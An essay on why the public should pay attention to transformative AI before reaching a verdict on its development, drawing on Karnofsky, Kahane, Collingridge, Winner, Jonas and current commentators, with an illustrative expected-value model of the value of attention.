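# Taking transformative AI seriously without endorsing its development

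## What it means to take AI seriously without endorsing it

Some people hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deserves close public attention whether or not anyone ought to build it. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) writes in *The left is missing out on AI* that "disliking something and ignoring it are different activities". In his view, much of the American left mocks AI and leaves the debate about it to others. He grants in the same passage that there are valid reasons to dislike the very existence of AI.

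The remark involves two questions that people often treat as one: how much AI matters, and whether anyone should build it. The *importance claim* is that advanced AI is, or may soon be, among the most consequential developments of our time, for good or ill. A *verdict on development* is a judgement that people should build AI, slow it, redirect it or stop it. The *independence claim* is that the reasons for public attention to AI hold whichever verdict is right. If so, a voter who wants data centres closed and an engineer who wants more of them have the same reason to find out what AI can do.

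The question matters in December 2026 because AI has become very good at some kinds of work, while people still dispute its effect on everything else. Chatbots are common, and developers now also run *agents*, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers. Yet the three researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will come to automate AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build the next. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises the work of economist Charles Jones, who thinks AI will likely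 be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

### How large a change counts as transformative

The standard definition of *transformative AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky was deciding where the foundation should put its effort, and he measured the importance of a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply. So he asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether progress in AI could compare with them.

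Because that definition leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
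- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a change.

A system can meet this test without resembling a human mind. Karnofsky's definition does not involve consciousness, and he allows that transformative AI might lack many human abilities. The term is therefore broader than *superintelligence*, which means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A machine that only sped up science might qualify. The change also does not have to be an improvement. Karnofsky's list includes weapons and surveillance as well as scientific discovery, and he left the risks of AI for a separate discussion.

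People new to the definition of transformative AI tend to imagine too small a change. Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct this in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. People who call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" therefore usually mean something far smaller than Open Philanthropy did.

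Other writers use "transformative" more loosely, which causes some confusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes electricity and the internet as both "transformative" and "normal". Electrification belongs to the second industrial revolution, so by Muehlhauser's measures it falls short of Karnofsky's threshold. When Kapoor and colleagues or Jones call advanced AI transformative, they may well mean less than Karnofsky did.

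The importance claim is also less demanding, since a technology on a par with electricity would be among the most consequential developments of our time even if it never matched the industrial revolution. One can therefore accept the importance claim while thinking that transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is unlikely or a long way off.

### What serious engagement asks of a person

*Serious engagement* with AI means learning how it works, weighing evidence about its effects and taking part in decisions about it. It does not require using AI. The essayist Freddie deBoer keeps large language models, the systems behind chatbots, out of his own work. But in *The Rage of the AI Guy* he argues at length about how these models produce text, how they invent facts and how earlier predictions of upheaval turned out. He recalls that many people expected the Human Genome Project to remake medicine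 and says it disappointed them. He contrasts AI with the car and electric light, whose effects anyone could see by walking outside. Models have since improved a good deal, so some of his examples of their failings are dated, but his demand to be shown a change in daily life holds up better.

DeBoer concludes that AI is "just not that big of a deal", so a person can evidently engage with the subject and still reject the claim that AI is important. Engaging with it does require examining the question before deciding.

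Taking AI seriously does not require admiring it. Kagan-Kans addresses readers who hate AI and does not ask them to stop hating it. Believing that AI is inevitable is hard to reconcile with engagement, since taking part in decisions about a technology makes sense only if those decisions can change something.

### Four combinations of answers

A person can think AI is momentous and also worth building, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he urges readers to face the dangers "squarely and without illusions" and warns them against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.

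Others think AI will be momentous and want its development stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, expects it to kill everyone and has called for an international halt to its development. He and the chief executives of AI companies largely agree about how powerful the technology will be. Kapoor and colleagues find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' view of what AI will do. They say this view leads those critics to focus on slowing improvements in AI capabilities.

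The view that AI is minor and harmful also has well-known defenders. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the computational linguist Emily Bender write in the opening of their book *The AI Con* that AI is not going to take your job, but it will make your job worse. Hanna repeated the line in an interview, Tech Policy Press' *Taking on the AI Con*. Bender and Hanna also repeat it in their summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, where they add that much of the purpose of AI is to remove people from the work.

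The remaining view, that AI is minor and harmless, has no prominent advocate, probably because people who expect little from AI, good or bad, have little reason to write about it. The lack of advocates is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold the view. DeBoer comes fairly close, but in the future he sketches, language models become modestly useful software and still have many social side effects, "most of them bad ones".

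"Minor" in these combinations describes the size of AI's effects on society as a whole. DeBoer has made his version of the claim measurable with a bet, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, as judged by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. He could win that bet even if AI made many people's work more miserable.

Someone can therefore think AI is harmful now, even gravely so, without thinking it is transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives surveillance as an example. A government with enough money can already use AI to watch people on a wide scale, which might irreversibly change the ability of authoritarian states to suppress dissent. The paper concludes that even this falls far short of an agricultural or industrial revolution. That is not a reason for indifference.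 Hanna and Bender also want public attention, but focused on bad jobs and inflated promises.

A slow effect can still be a major one. Jones ranks AI above every other technology of the modern era, yet he expects modest growth from it for years. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that to call AI normal "is not to understate its impact". Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question, and he also notes that the pair never called it unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is momentous, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as organisations change.

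Two kinds of people fit none of the four combinations. The first think AI is momentous but have not decided whether it is good or bad. Karnofsky is one of them, at least about the long run. Introducing his blog series *The Most Important Century*, he wrote that it was "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing", and he ended the series with a *Call to Vigilance* instead of a call to action. For someone in his position, the independence claim matters most, because he would have no grounds for asking people to attend to AI if they first needed a verdict on it.

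Bender (2026) objects to the very question of how important AI is. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text or match photographs of faces are separate systems, and she says that putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. If she is right, asking how much AI matters is a little like asking how much machinery matters. Her objection applies to a lot of loose talk about AI. It applies less to Karnofsky's definition, because that definition is based on what AI can do and how that affects the world, which means a group of unrelated systems could meet it as well as a single one.

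### Two readings of the independence claim

The independence claim can be a point of logic or a prediction about what happens when people talk about AI. On the logical reading, the importance of AI does not imply that people should or should not build it.

The philosopher Guy Kahane holds in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, apart from what it leads to. The greater the difference, the more attention and concern the thing merits. Kahane's examples include Hitler and the Enlightenment. In a companion paper, *Importance, Fame, And Death*, he adds that the impact may be "incredibly negative" and that importance in this sense is not a moral notion.

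Let V₁ be the value of a world with advanced AI and V₀ the value of a world without it (the notation is not Kahane's). The importance of AI depends on the size of the gap, |V₁ − V₀|, but whether it should be built depends, roughly, on whether V₁ − V₀ is positive or negative. Someone can therefore know that AI is important without knowing whether it should be built.

Kahane raises a difficulty for his own account. Napoleon was obviously important, but if the good and harm he did largely cancelled out, his net effect would be close to zero and the account would seem to make him trivial. Kahane suggests that Napoleon still made a great difference to which things had value, both positive and negative, though he is not sure that this solves the problem. AI could easily turn out the same way, with large benefits and large harms that nearly cancel out, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody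 needed to pay attention to it. The total amount of change, with gains and losses counted separately, seems to be what calls for attention.

Also, only people concerned with a domain need to pay attention to what is important in it. Kahane remarks that he may justifiably stay ignorant of immensely important events in Moldovan history. No one has that excuse with transformative AI, because a change comparable to the industrial revolution would affect almost everyone.

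The two beliefs can still be connected in a particular person's mind. Yudkowsky thinks AI is momentous because he expects it to kill everyone, and he opposes developing it for the same reason. On the logical reading, AI's importance just doesn't settle by itself whether to endorse its development. That also depends on whether its effects would be good or bad, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Much of the dispute concerns the *practical reading*, which holds that drawing public attention to AI does not favour one verdict over another. This is a causal claim, and it could be false even though the logical reading is true. Talk of a technology's enormous power might bring its makers investors, recruits and influence with governments. It might also alarm the public into demanding limits. Kahane writes that fame is roughly what importance merits, but that people and things also become important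 by being famous. Stendhal, for example, became more influential as more people read him. If AI gains importance from attention in the same way, anyone who calls it momentous helps a little to make it so, whatever their verdict.

*Time* magazine's choice of the "Architects of AI" as its 2025 Person of the Year shows how the two readings can differ. The editor, Sam Jacobs, wrote that the magazine was recognising a force that had dominated the year's headlines "for better or for worse", as CBS News reported in *Time's 2025 Person of the Year goes to "the architects of AI"*. Deseret News (2025) noted that he stressed impact, not necessarily moral virtue. This treats AI as important without endorsing it, as the logical reading allows. But Jacobs also wrote that there would be "no turning back or opting out", as Axios quoted in *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025).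 A reader who accepts this has given up on stopping AI before weighing any argument for doing so. Jacobs did leave room for slowing or redirecting AI, because he went on to say that each of us can play a role in determining its future. Still, he could have recognised AI's importance without ruling out a halt. How often such claims accompany talk of importance, and how much they sway the people who hear them, are empirical questions.

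## The argument for paying attention before reaching a verdict

When Karnofsky finished *The Most Important Century* in 2021, he thought transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He could not say with confidence which actions would help and which would make things worse, so he did not end by asking readers to sign a petition or give money, as writers with such views usually do.

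In *Call to Vigilance*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that neither the "excitement and motion" of somebody who has spotted a billion-dollar company nor "fear and avoidance" fit the situation. His own mood mixed urgency with hesitance, and he found it hard to convey. He advised people to do whatever is robustly good today, meaning good on most views of how AI will turn out, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time comes. They might study AI and the policies that affect it, move towards a relevant career, or get to know others who are interested.

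Karnofsky's hesitation came from a conflict he had just described in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. People who take what he calls the "caution" view fear a rushed transition above all, so they want to slow things down and build trust between the major powers. People who take the "competition" view care most about who gets there first, so they want to speed up the countries or companies they trust. An action that looks vital to one group often looks harmful to the other. Karnofsky gave weight to both views and did not know which mattered more.

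Much depended on the *alignment problem* of making advanced AI do what its makers intend. Specialists disagreed about how hard it was. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

Karnofsky's short list of robustly good actions included research on alignment and on open strategic questions, work towards more thoughtful governments, and efforts to build a larger community of people who take transformative AI seriously. The list is less neutral than it looks, because research that makes AI easier to control may also make it easier to sell. Someone who wants development stopped might therefore not count that research as robustly good.

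Some of this advice is now out of date. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by the time of a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in which he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take up. He no longer thought useful work was hard to find. Anyone who had spent the years between preparing could now start on that work, which is roughly what he had hoped for in 2021.

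### What happens when people look away

Kagan-Kans has a more political reason for early attention. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argues that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for debating it, so a movement that stays out of the debate gives up that influence. Dismissal also discourages action, because critics who think AI is fake see no need to regulate it or prepare for it and can wait for the bubble to burst. Kagan-Kans gives the example of the magazine *n+1*, which predicted in autumn 2025 that improvement would stall, a few weeks before companies released three much stronger models.

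Kagan-Kans also criticizes dismissing AI on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next word. Carbon dioxide makes up just 0.04% of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet because its molecules absorb infrared radiation. Similarly, we can't judge how much a model matters from a simple-sounding description of how it works. Kagan-Kans is right, but his argument only removes a bad reason for thinking AI unimportant and is not evidence that AI is important.

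Kagan-Kans's evidence that the left ignores AI is thinner, consisting largely of lines from four magazines and some popular social media posts. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants, but only 28% of Democratic ones, used AI for work every day, though this measures use rather than engagement. He exempts many politicians, among them Bernie Sanders. A historian replied beneath the article that humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots work than about students who rely on them before learning the basics. *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (Jutel, 2026) calls the AI industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources" and describes it as an attempt to monopolise human intellectual and creative work. Someone who believes that has good reason to keep watching the industry. The argument about abdication therefore applies to people who have stopped paying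 attention to AI, and nobody has counted how many of its critics have done so.

In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Alice Cecile (2026), a programmer and former ecologist, addresses people who hate AI and counts herself on their side. She blames AI for mass surveillance, for threatening the livelihoods of billions of workers and for unsustainable carbon emissions. But she thinks that nobody can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and that governments can barely regulate it. She concludes that people must adapt to AI even if they do not use it.

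Cecile places worries about human extinction "somewhere between worrying and delusional", so her case for paying attention does not depend on the most dramatic forecasts. It hardly depends on AI working, either. She expects terrible disruption if AI works and a terrible crash if it turns out to be a scam or a bubble, and in both cases people would have been wise to pay attention.

Cecile's claim that AI is here to stay is open to dispute. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, objects to *technological determinism*, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) argues that this idea hides human decisions and makes their results look inevitable. The disagreement affects what paying attention can achieve. An attentive public could still refuse or redirect AI if Devlin is right, but if Cecile is right, it could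 only choose how to live with AI.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman compares the dismissal of AI to climate change denial. He recalls that climate deniers retreated from saying that the planet was not warming to saying that people were not the cause, and then that the warming would be mild. In June 2026 he accused the left of a similar retreat over AI. Sceptics first called it autocomplete, then said it could mimic but never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that the whole industry was a bubble.

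The comparison describes a habit of argument fairly well, but it is weaker as evidence about AI. People can keep changing their objections to a false claim too. Climate scientists can also simulate future climates with physical models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the dangers of AI at least as seriously as Bregman does, acknowledges in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has comparable models for AI. The best available numbers are people's subjective probabilities.

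Climate change is also a poor model for paying attention before reaching a verdict, since most people who accept that the planet is warming agree that warming is bad, while people who accept that AI is momentous still disagree about what to do. Bregman rejects a moratorium because he expects that data centres blocked in California would be built in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and he wants democracies to build faster. He describes "AI denial" as a refusal to engage seriously, on the assumption that shouting "no" loudly enough will make the future go away. This description conflates people who refuse to engage with people who oppose AI development after thinking seriously about it, such as Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt.

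### The argument step by step

These writers disagree about extinction, about boycotts and about whether democracies should build more AI. The argument that they more or less share goes like this:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. If it does, a good collective choice about AI will be worth far more than a bad one.
3. Public attention now makes a good choice more likely.
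4. The attention costs less than this improvement is worth, after allowing for the chance that AI turns out not to be transformative.
5. People ought to pay attention to something when the expected benefit to everyone affected is greater than the cost.
6. So the public ought to pay attention to AI now, whichever choice about it is right.

The first and third premises are factual, and the fifth is moral. The second and fourth combine predictions about what would happen with judgements about how good or bad it would be. None of the premises is about whether anyone should build AI.

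The fourth premise is easy to overlook because people can forget that attention to one subject leaves less for others. Legislators have limited time, newspapers have limited space, and someone who spends an evening reading about AI does not spend it reading about malaria.

A second moral argument leads to the same conclusion. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that the leading companies are doing something irreversible and dangerous "without public consent". Devlin reports that people are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how technology develops. If people have a right to a say in changes that will remake their lives, they need enough understanding to exercise it. That would hold even if the public chose no more wisely than the engineers, so the third premise would no longer matter much. But the argument would then be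 about fairness, and it would not show that attention leads to better results.

### A worked example

None of these writers puts the whole argument into numbers. The formula below is an illustration that comes from none of them, and its figures do not measure anything:

Net value of attention = *p* × *q* × *S* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that AI is transformative, and *q* is the amount by which attention raises society's chance of making the right choice. *S* is the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the attention.

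Suppose the right choice is worth 100 units and the wrong choice −100, so *S* is 200. Without public attention, society is as likely to choose wrongly as rightly, so the expected value is zero. Attention raises the chance of choosing rightly from 0.5 to 0.6, so *q* is 0.1. The expected value is now 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20. Multiplying *q* by *S* also gives 20.

| | If building is right | If stopping is right |
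|---|---|---|
| Value if society builds | 100 | −100 |
| Value if society stops | −100 | 100 |
| Expected value without attention | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value with attention | 20 | 20 |

The bottom row is the same in both columns, so even someone who has no idea whether to build AI can work out the value of attention. If AI is certain to be transformative, attention yields a gain of 20 units, before subtracting the resources it uses. If the chance is only one in ten, the gain falls to 2. Attention that uses 5 units of resources is therefore worthwhile only in the first case.

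The formula assigns no value to attention if AI fails to be transformative, and Cecile gives a good reason to doubt that. An ordinary technology can still cause job losses or a financial crash, and attention might help there too. Suppose the stakes in that case are 20 units, a tenth as large, and attention again improves the odds by 0.1, making it worth 2 units. With a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI, its expected value is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 units, nearly double the earlier figure. People who expect little from AI may therefore have more reason to attend to it than the formula suggests, though mostly because of its ordinary effects.

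Real decisions about AI involve more than a single choice between building and stopping. Of the four quantities, *q* is the hardest to estimate. Later sections test *p*, *c* and *q*, in that order.

### When attention favours one side

The two columns of the table match only because attention improves society's judgement by the same amount whichever choice is right. Karnofsky describes how this can fail in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He imagines someone who wants to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so the friend absorbs only that one. The friend then says that people he likes had better build AI first, and goes to help them.

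Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he does not name them. He worries most about national security officials, whom he regards as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries, so he has mixed feelings about spreading the bare message that AI is important and may arrive soon.

The worked example can include such a push. Suppose that AI is certain to be transformative, and that attention still improves society's judgement by 0.1 but also makes society 0.15 more likely to build, whether or not building is right. If building is right, the chance of choosing rightly rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and attention is worth 50 units. If stopping is right, the chance drops to 0.45, and attention does 10 units of harm. People who are sure AI should be stopped therefore have a reason to want less public attention to it, while people who are sure it should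 be built have a reason to want more.

Somebody who thinks the two verdicts equally likely can average the results, which gives 20 again because the push towards building cancels out. So the argument holds for an undecided person, but only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and they may not be. If AI could kill everyone, wrongly building it would be a permanent mistake, whereas a society that wrongly stopped could start again later. If the stakes rise to 1,000 units in the case where stopping is right, attention does 50 units of harm in that case and the average falls to zero.

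Attention could also lead to a ban on a technology that would have benefited people. People's verdict on AI also affects what they count as a harm, since supporters and opponents would disagree about whether any investment that attention attracts is a benefit.

Karnofsky published his series despite this problem, and he took some precautions. He chose a title about a century because he expected it to excite the people he was worried about less than the people he wanted to reach. He raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing dates, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He does not accept that warnings about AI have done more harm than good so far. He thinks that without them the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been working on the danger. No one can observe that world, and he admits he may have got the trade-offs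 wrong.

### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you decide by multiplying the reward by its probability, he can always name a fortune large enough to make handing over the wallet look sensible. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

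The formula above multiplies a probability by a stake, so it seems open to the same abuse. Anyone could demand attention for any fantasy by assigning it an enormous *S*.

Bengio answers that the probabilities involved in AI are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. That figure is now three years old, and it is an estimate of something narrower than *p*, because AI could transform society without coming close to ending it. Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts are higher, and they are closer to what the formula requires. Both sets of numbers are guesses by people who follow the subject, and anyone who distrusts them will not find Bengio's answer very satisfying.

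Bengio's other, more useful point is that the losses do not have to be infinite, because AI could do a great deal of harm well short of extinction. With finite stakes, a low enough probability defeats the argument. If *S* is again 200 and *q* is 0.1, and attention takes 1 unit, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5%. At a probability of one in a million, *S* would have to be 10 million, or 50,000 times its original value, to justify the same attention. Somebody who fixes the stakes first, at about the scale of the industrial revolution, avoids the mugger's tactic of raising them as the probability falls.

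Karnofsky does not always keep within those limits. His series discusses a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy, whose fate people in this century might decide. If *S* includes the value of that civilisation, the stakes are so large that almost any probability would justify attention, and the objection is fair. But the case for public attention doesn't depend on stakes that large. A one-in-ten chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within a lifetime would be reason enough for most people to pay attention.

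A similar worry applies to individuals, since one citizen's reading cannot plausibly raise society's chance of choosing well by 0.1. If 100 million people contributed equally to that improvement, each would add one billionth. But each would also make only one hundred-millionth of the total effort, so the ratio of benefit to effort would be the same as for the whole public. Voting works in much the same way. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, though, so someone who counts only their own interests has little reason to make the effort.

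### Claims that are hard to test

Critics of *The Most Important Century* find its central claims too vague to confirm or refute, and the definitions give them grounds. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether that had happened. "Most important century" has a similar problem. The Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two senses. In the more extreme and less likely one, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. A reader who accepts the phrase may be agreeing to a much milder claim.

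Karnofsky offers a more concrete idea, which he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". One can at least ask whether AI systems have taken over the work of scientists. He also gives dates against which his forecast can be checked. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, then by his own numbers its chance of arriving by 2100 should fall only from about 67% to 63%. If it has not arrived by 2060, the chance should fall to about one in three. His forecast is testable, but mostly on a timescale too long to help anyone deciding what to read this year.

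The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) points out in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* that AI might meet a sharper definition, one precise enough for forecasting, without changing the world very much. For example, Bregman's list of achievements includes AI passing the medical licensing exam and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone can check these milestones, but neither transformed society by itself. It is hard to find a definition that is easy to test and also guarantees that whatever meets it will be important.

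How much a rough definition weakens the claim depends on what the claim is for. The Cold Takes page *most important century*, Karnofsky's summary of the series, concludes that his thesis is likely enough that the world urgently needs to give it more attention. That conclusion requires only that the probability pass some threshold. If attention becomes worthwhile at 5%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 15% or 60%, and a rough definition may be good enough to tell that the figure is above 5%. A rough definition is much less useful to a government deciding whether to close data centres, because the case for such a costly step may well depend on whether the figure is 15% or 60%.

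### Withholding a verdict while others decide

Marcus thinks it is already time for a public boycott. In his view, the AI companies have no serious plan for dealing with the risks of generative AI, and neither does the US government, which he considers too close to the industry. He does not worry much about extinction and suspects that some of the companies' warnings are marketing, but he thinks the remaining risks are reason enough to act. From that position, a call for vigilance can look like an excuse, because companies go on building while the public reads, and a citizen who declines to take a side in practice sides with the companies.

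Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding, because the independence claim does not require anyone to withhold a verdict. Marcus has reached a verdict and pays attention to AI constantly. His boycott would also need many people to learn enough about AI to see why they should join.

Karnofsky had also reached a partial verdict. In the 2023 post on Cold Takes, he wrote that he would by default favour slowing everything down if that were possible. He doubted that it was, and he was unsure which of the available steps would help. Someone in that position can be uncertain about policy and still have a view about which direction things should go.

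Some steps are useful whatever the final verdict. Bregman wants governments to hire many more experts and to set up well-funded bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models. A government would need people who could recognise such a model whether it meant to ban or subsidise them. Bengio observes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts at most intellectual work. People who put off all preparation until they are certain may find that AI has become too entrenched to change, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

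These steps do not fully answer Marcus, because companies can go on building while people take them. According to 80,000 Hours, the 39 projects Karnofsky later recommended are opportunities to make AI safer, and people could complete all of them without deciding whether anyone should be developing it. Waiting to reach a verdict is reasonable while the important choices can be reversed, but Marcus believes the companies are already doing something irreversible. Anyone who agrees with him has to act on their best current judgement, even if another year of study might have changed it.

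## Whether a technology should be debated before it arrives

The fear that people will confront a technology too late is older than the debate about AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this is seldom possible. This problem is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. In the central passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time everyone can see them, "control has become costly and slow".

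Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but the changes are hard to make because so much else depends on cars.

Electricity shows how a technology becomes entrenched. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet from the British think tank Demos, retell how Thomas Edison first put small generating plants in homes and offices around New York. He lost a fight for investment to his rival Nikola Tesla, and a centralised grid became the standard. Anyone who wants to go back to small local generators now has to deal with planning rules, land use and building design as well as the generators.

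Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he wanted people to choose *corrigible* technologies, whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Many small power stations are more corrigible than a few huge ones. His warning signs of an inflexible technology included long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. AI has some of these too, since data centres need a great deal of capital, special chips and large power supplies. The programs are easier to alter, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

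He also expected competition to make correction harder. When firms or countries all expect the future to depend on one technology, they race to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Bregman's fear that data centres blocked in California would be built in Abu Dhabi instead illustrates how a rival can discourage a government from changing course.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can tell how much of it to buy without some idea of what may go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can choose between two versions of a technology. The first is worth 100 units, and undoing it would cost 80 if it proved harmful. The second is worth 90, and undoing it would cost 10. If *h* is the chance that the country will have to undo its choice, the first version is worth 100 − 80*h* and the second 90 − 10*h*. The flexible version is better only if *h* is above one in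 seven. Somebody therefore has to estimate *h* to make this choice, whereas Collingridge held that one could judge flexibility from the technology alone.

Croy concludes that developers should always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue, and that people's knowledge of most technologies' effects falls somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Knowledge of AI in 2026 is also in this range, since people have seen enough of it to make some reliable predictions but have not yet rebuilt their cities around it.

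### Sleepwalking and the worse forecast

Collingridge assumed that people would control a technology if they knew enough about it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, thought that people mostly do not examine how technologies affect their lives. By convention, engineers deal with how a machine works and everyone else merely picks it up, uses it and puts it down, so no one asks how it changes the life around it. Winner describes a driver who sees a neighbour walking down the street and tries to invite him to dinner. He honks, shouts over the traffic and holds up the car behind, but the neighbour never hears the invitation. Knowing how an engine works or what the traffic laws are would not have helped anyone foresee that driving would get in the way of such a conversation.

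Winner compares new technologies to contracts that people sign first and read afterwards. He calls this habit *technological somnambulism*, or sleepwalking, and distinguishes it from technological determinism because a sleepwalker can wake up and choose. He also scorns experts who forecast the "impacts" of a technology as though they were bound to happen, likening them to people who get run over by a bulldozer and then measure the tread marks.

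Winner's preface contains an early version of the independence claim. He observes that nobody supposes a literary critic hates books, but people who examine technology critically are called "antitechnology". He sees the label as a way of stopping a discussion that ought to grow.

Winner's examples give only limited support to early debate. None of the engineers who developed television meant it to become a babysitter, and he admits that in the 1930s people would have laughed at a forecast of seven hours' viewing a day. Even an attentive public would probably not have foreseen these outcomes. The television example better supports watching a technology closely as people adopt it than debating it before it exists.

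In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give greater weight to the worse one. He argued that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it takes small steps, whereas modern technology takes enormous steps very quickly. He also argued that people are free to take the first step but then find the later ones hard to avoid, which is close to Collingridge's point about entrenchment.

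Jonas's main argument is that nobody may stake the existence of humanity for the sake of an improvement, however splendid. He accepted that people may stake what belongs to them, and that in practice they cannot avoid staking some of what belongs to others. But he allowed a gamble with humanity's existence only to escape an equally terrible threat. He also thought that imagining the loss of something, and fearing it, shows people how much they value it. He therefore considered it a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology, even uncertain ones.

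Jonas's rule is a strong reason for paying attention, but it also favours restraint in development wherever building could end in catastrophe and waiting could not. It gives less guidance when both sides predict catastrophe. Someone who thinks a hostile state will build superintelligence first can claim Jonas's exception for desperate cases, and the rule does not settle whether that outcome would be worse than the disaster that building could cause.

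Alarm about a new technology can also narrow the debate over it. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy's warnings about new technologies, calls the debate that Joy started "a form of tunnel vision" because it left out the many ways a society responds to a new technology. As a result, the remedies people proposed, such as scientists refusing to do certain work, looked feeble beside the threat.

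### Why the public should take part

Justifying public debate requires a further argument, because officials or scientists could act on everything Collingridge and Jonas recommended without consulting anybody. In the 1970s, a committee of eleven scientists, all already working in the field, called for a voluntary pause in some genetic research.

Wilsdon and Willis argue for *upstream engagement*, involving the public while a technology's direction is still open and before products exist. They wrote after the British government had held a national debate on genetically modified crops too late to affect the research. Rogers-Hayden (2007) writes in *Moving engagement upstream* that such a debate may serve "only token purposes" when commercial commitments have already fixed the important decisions.

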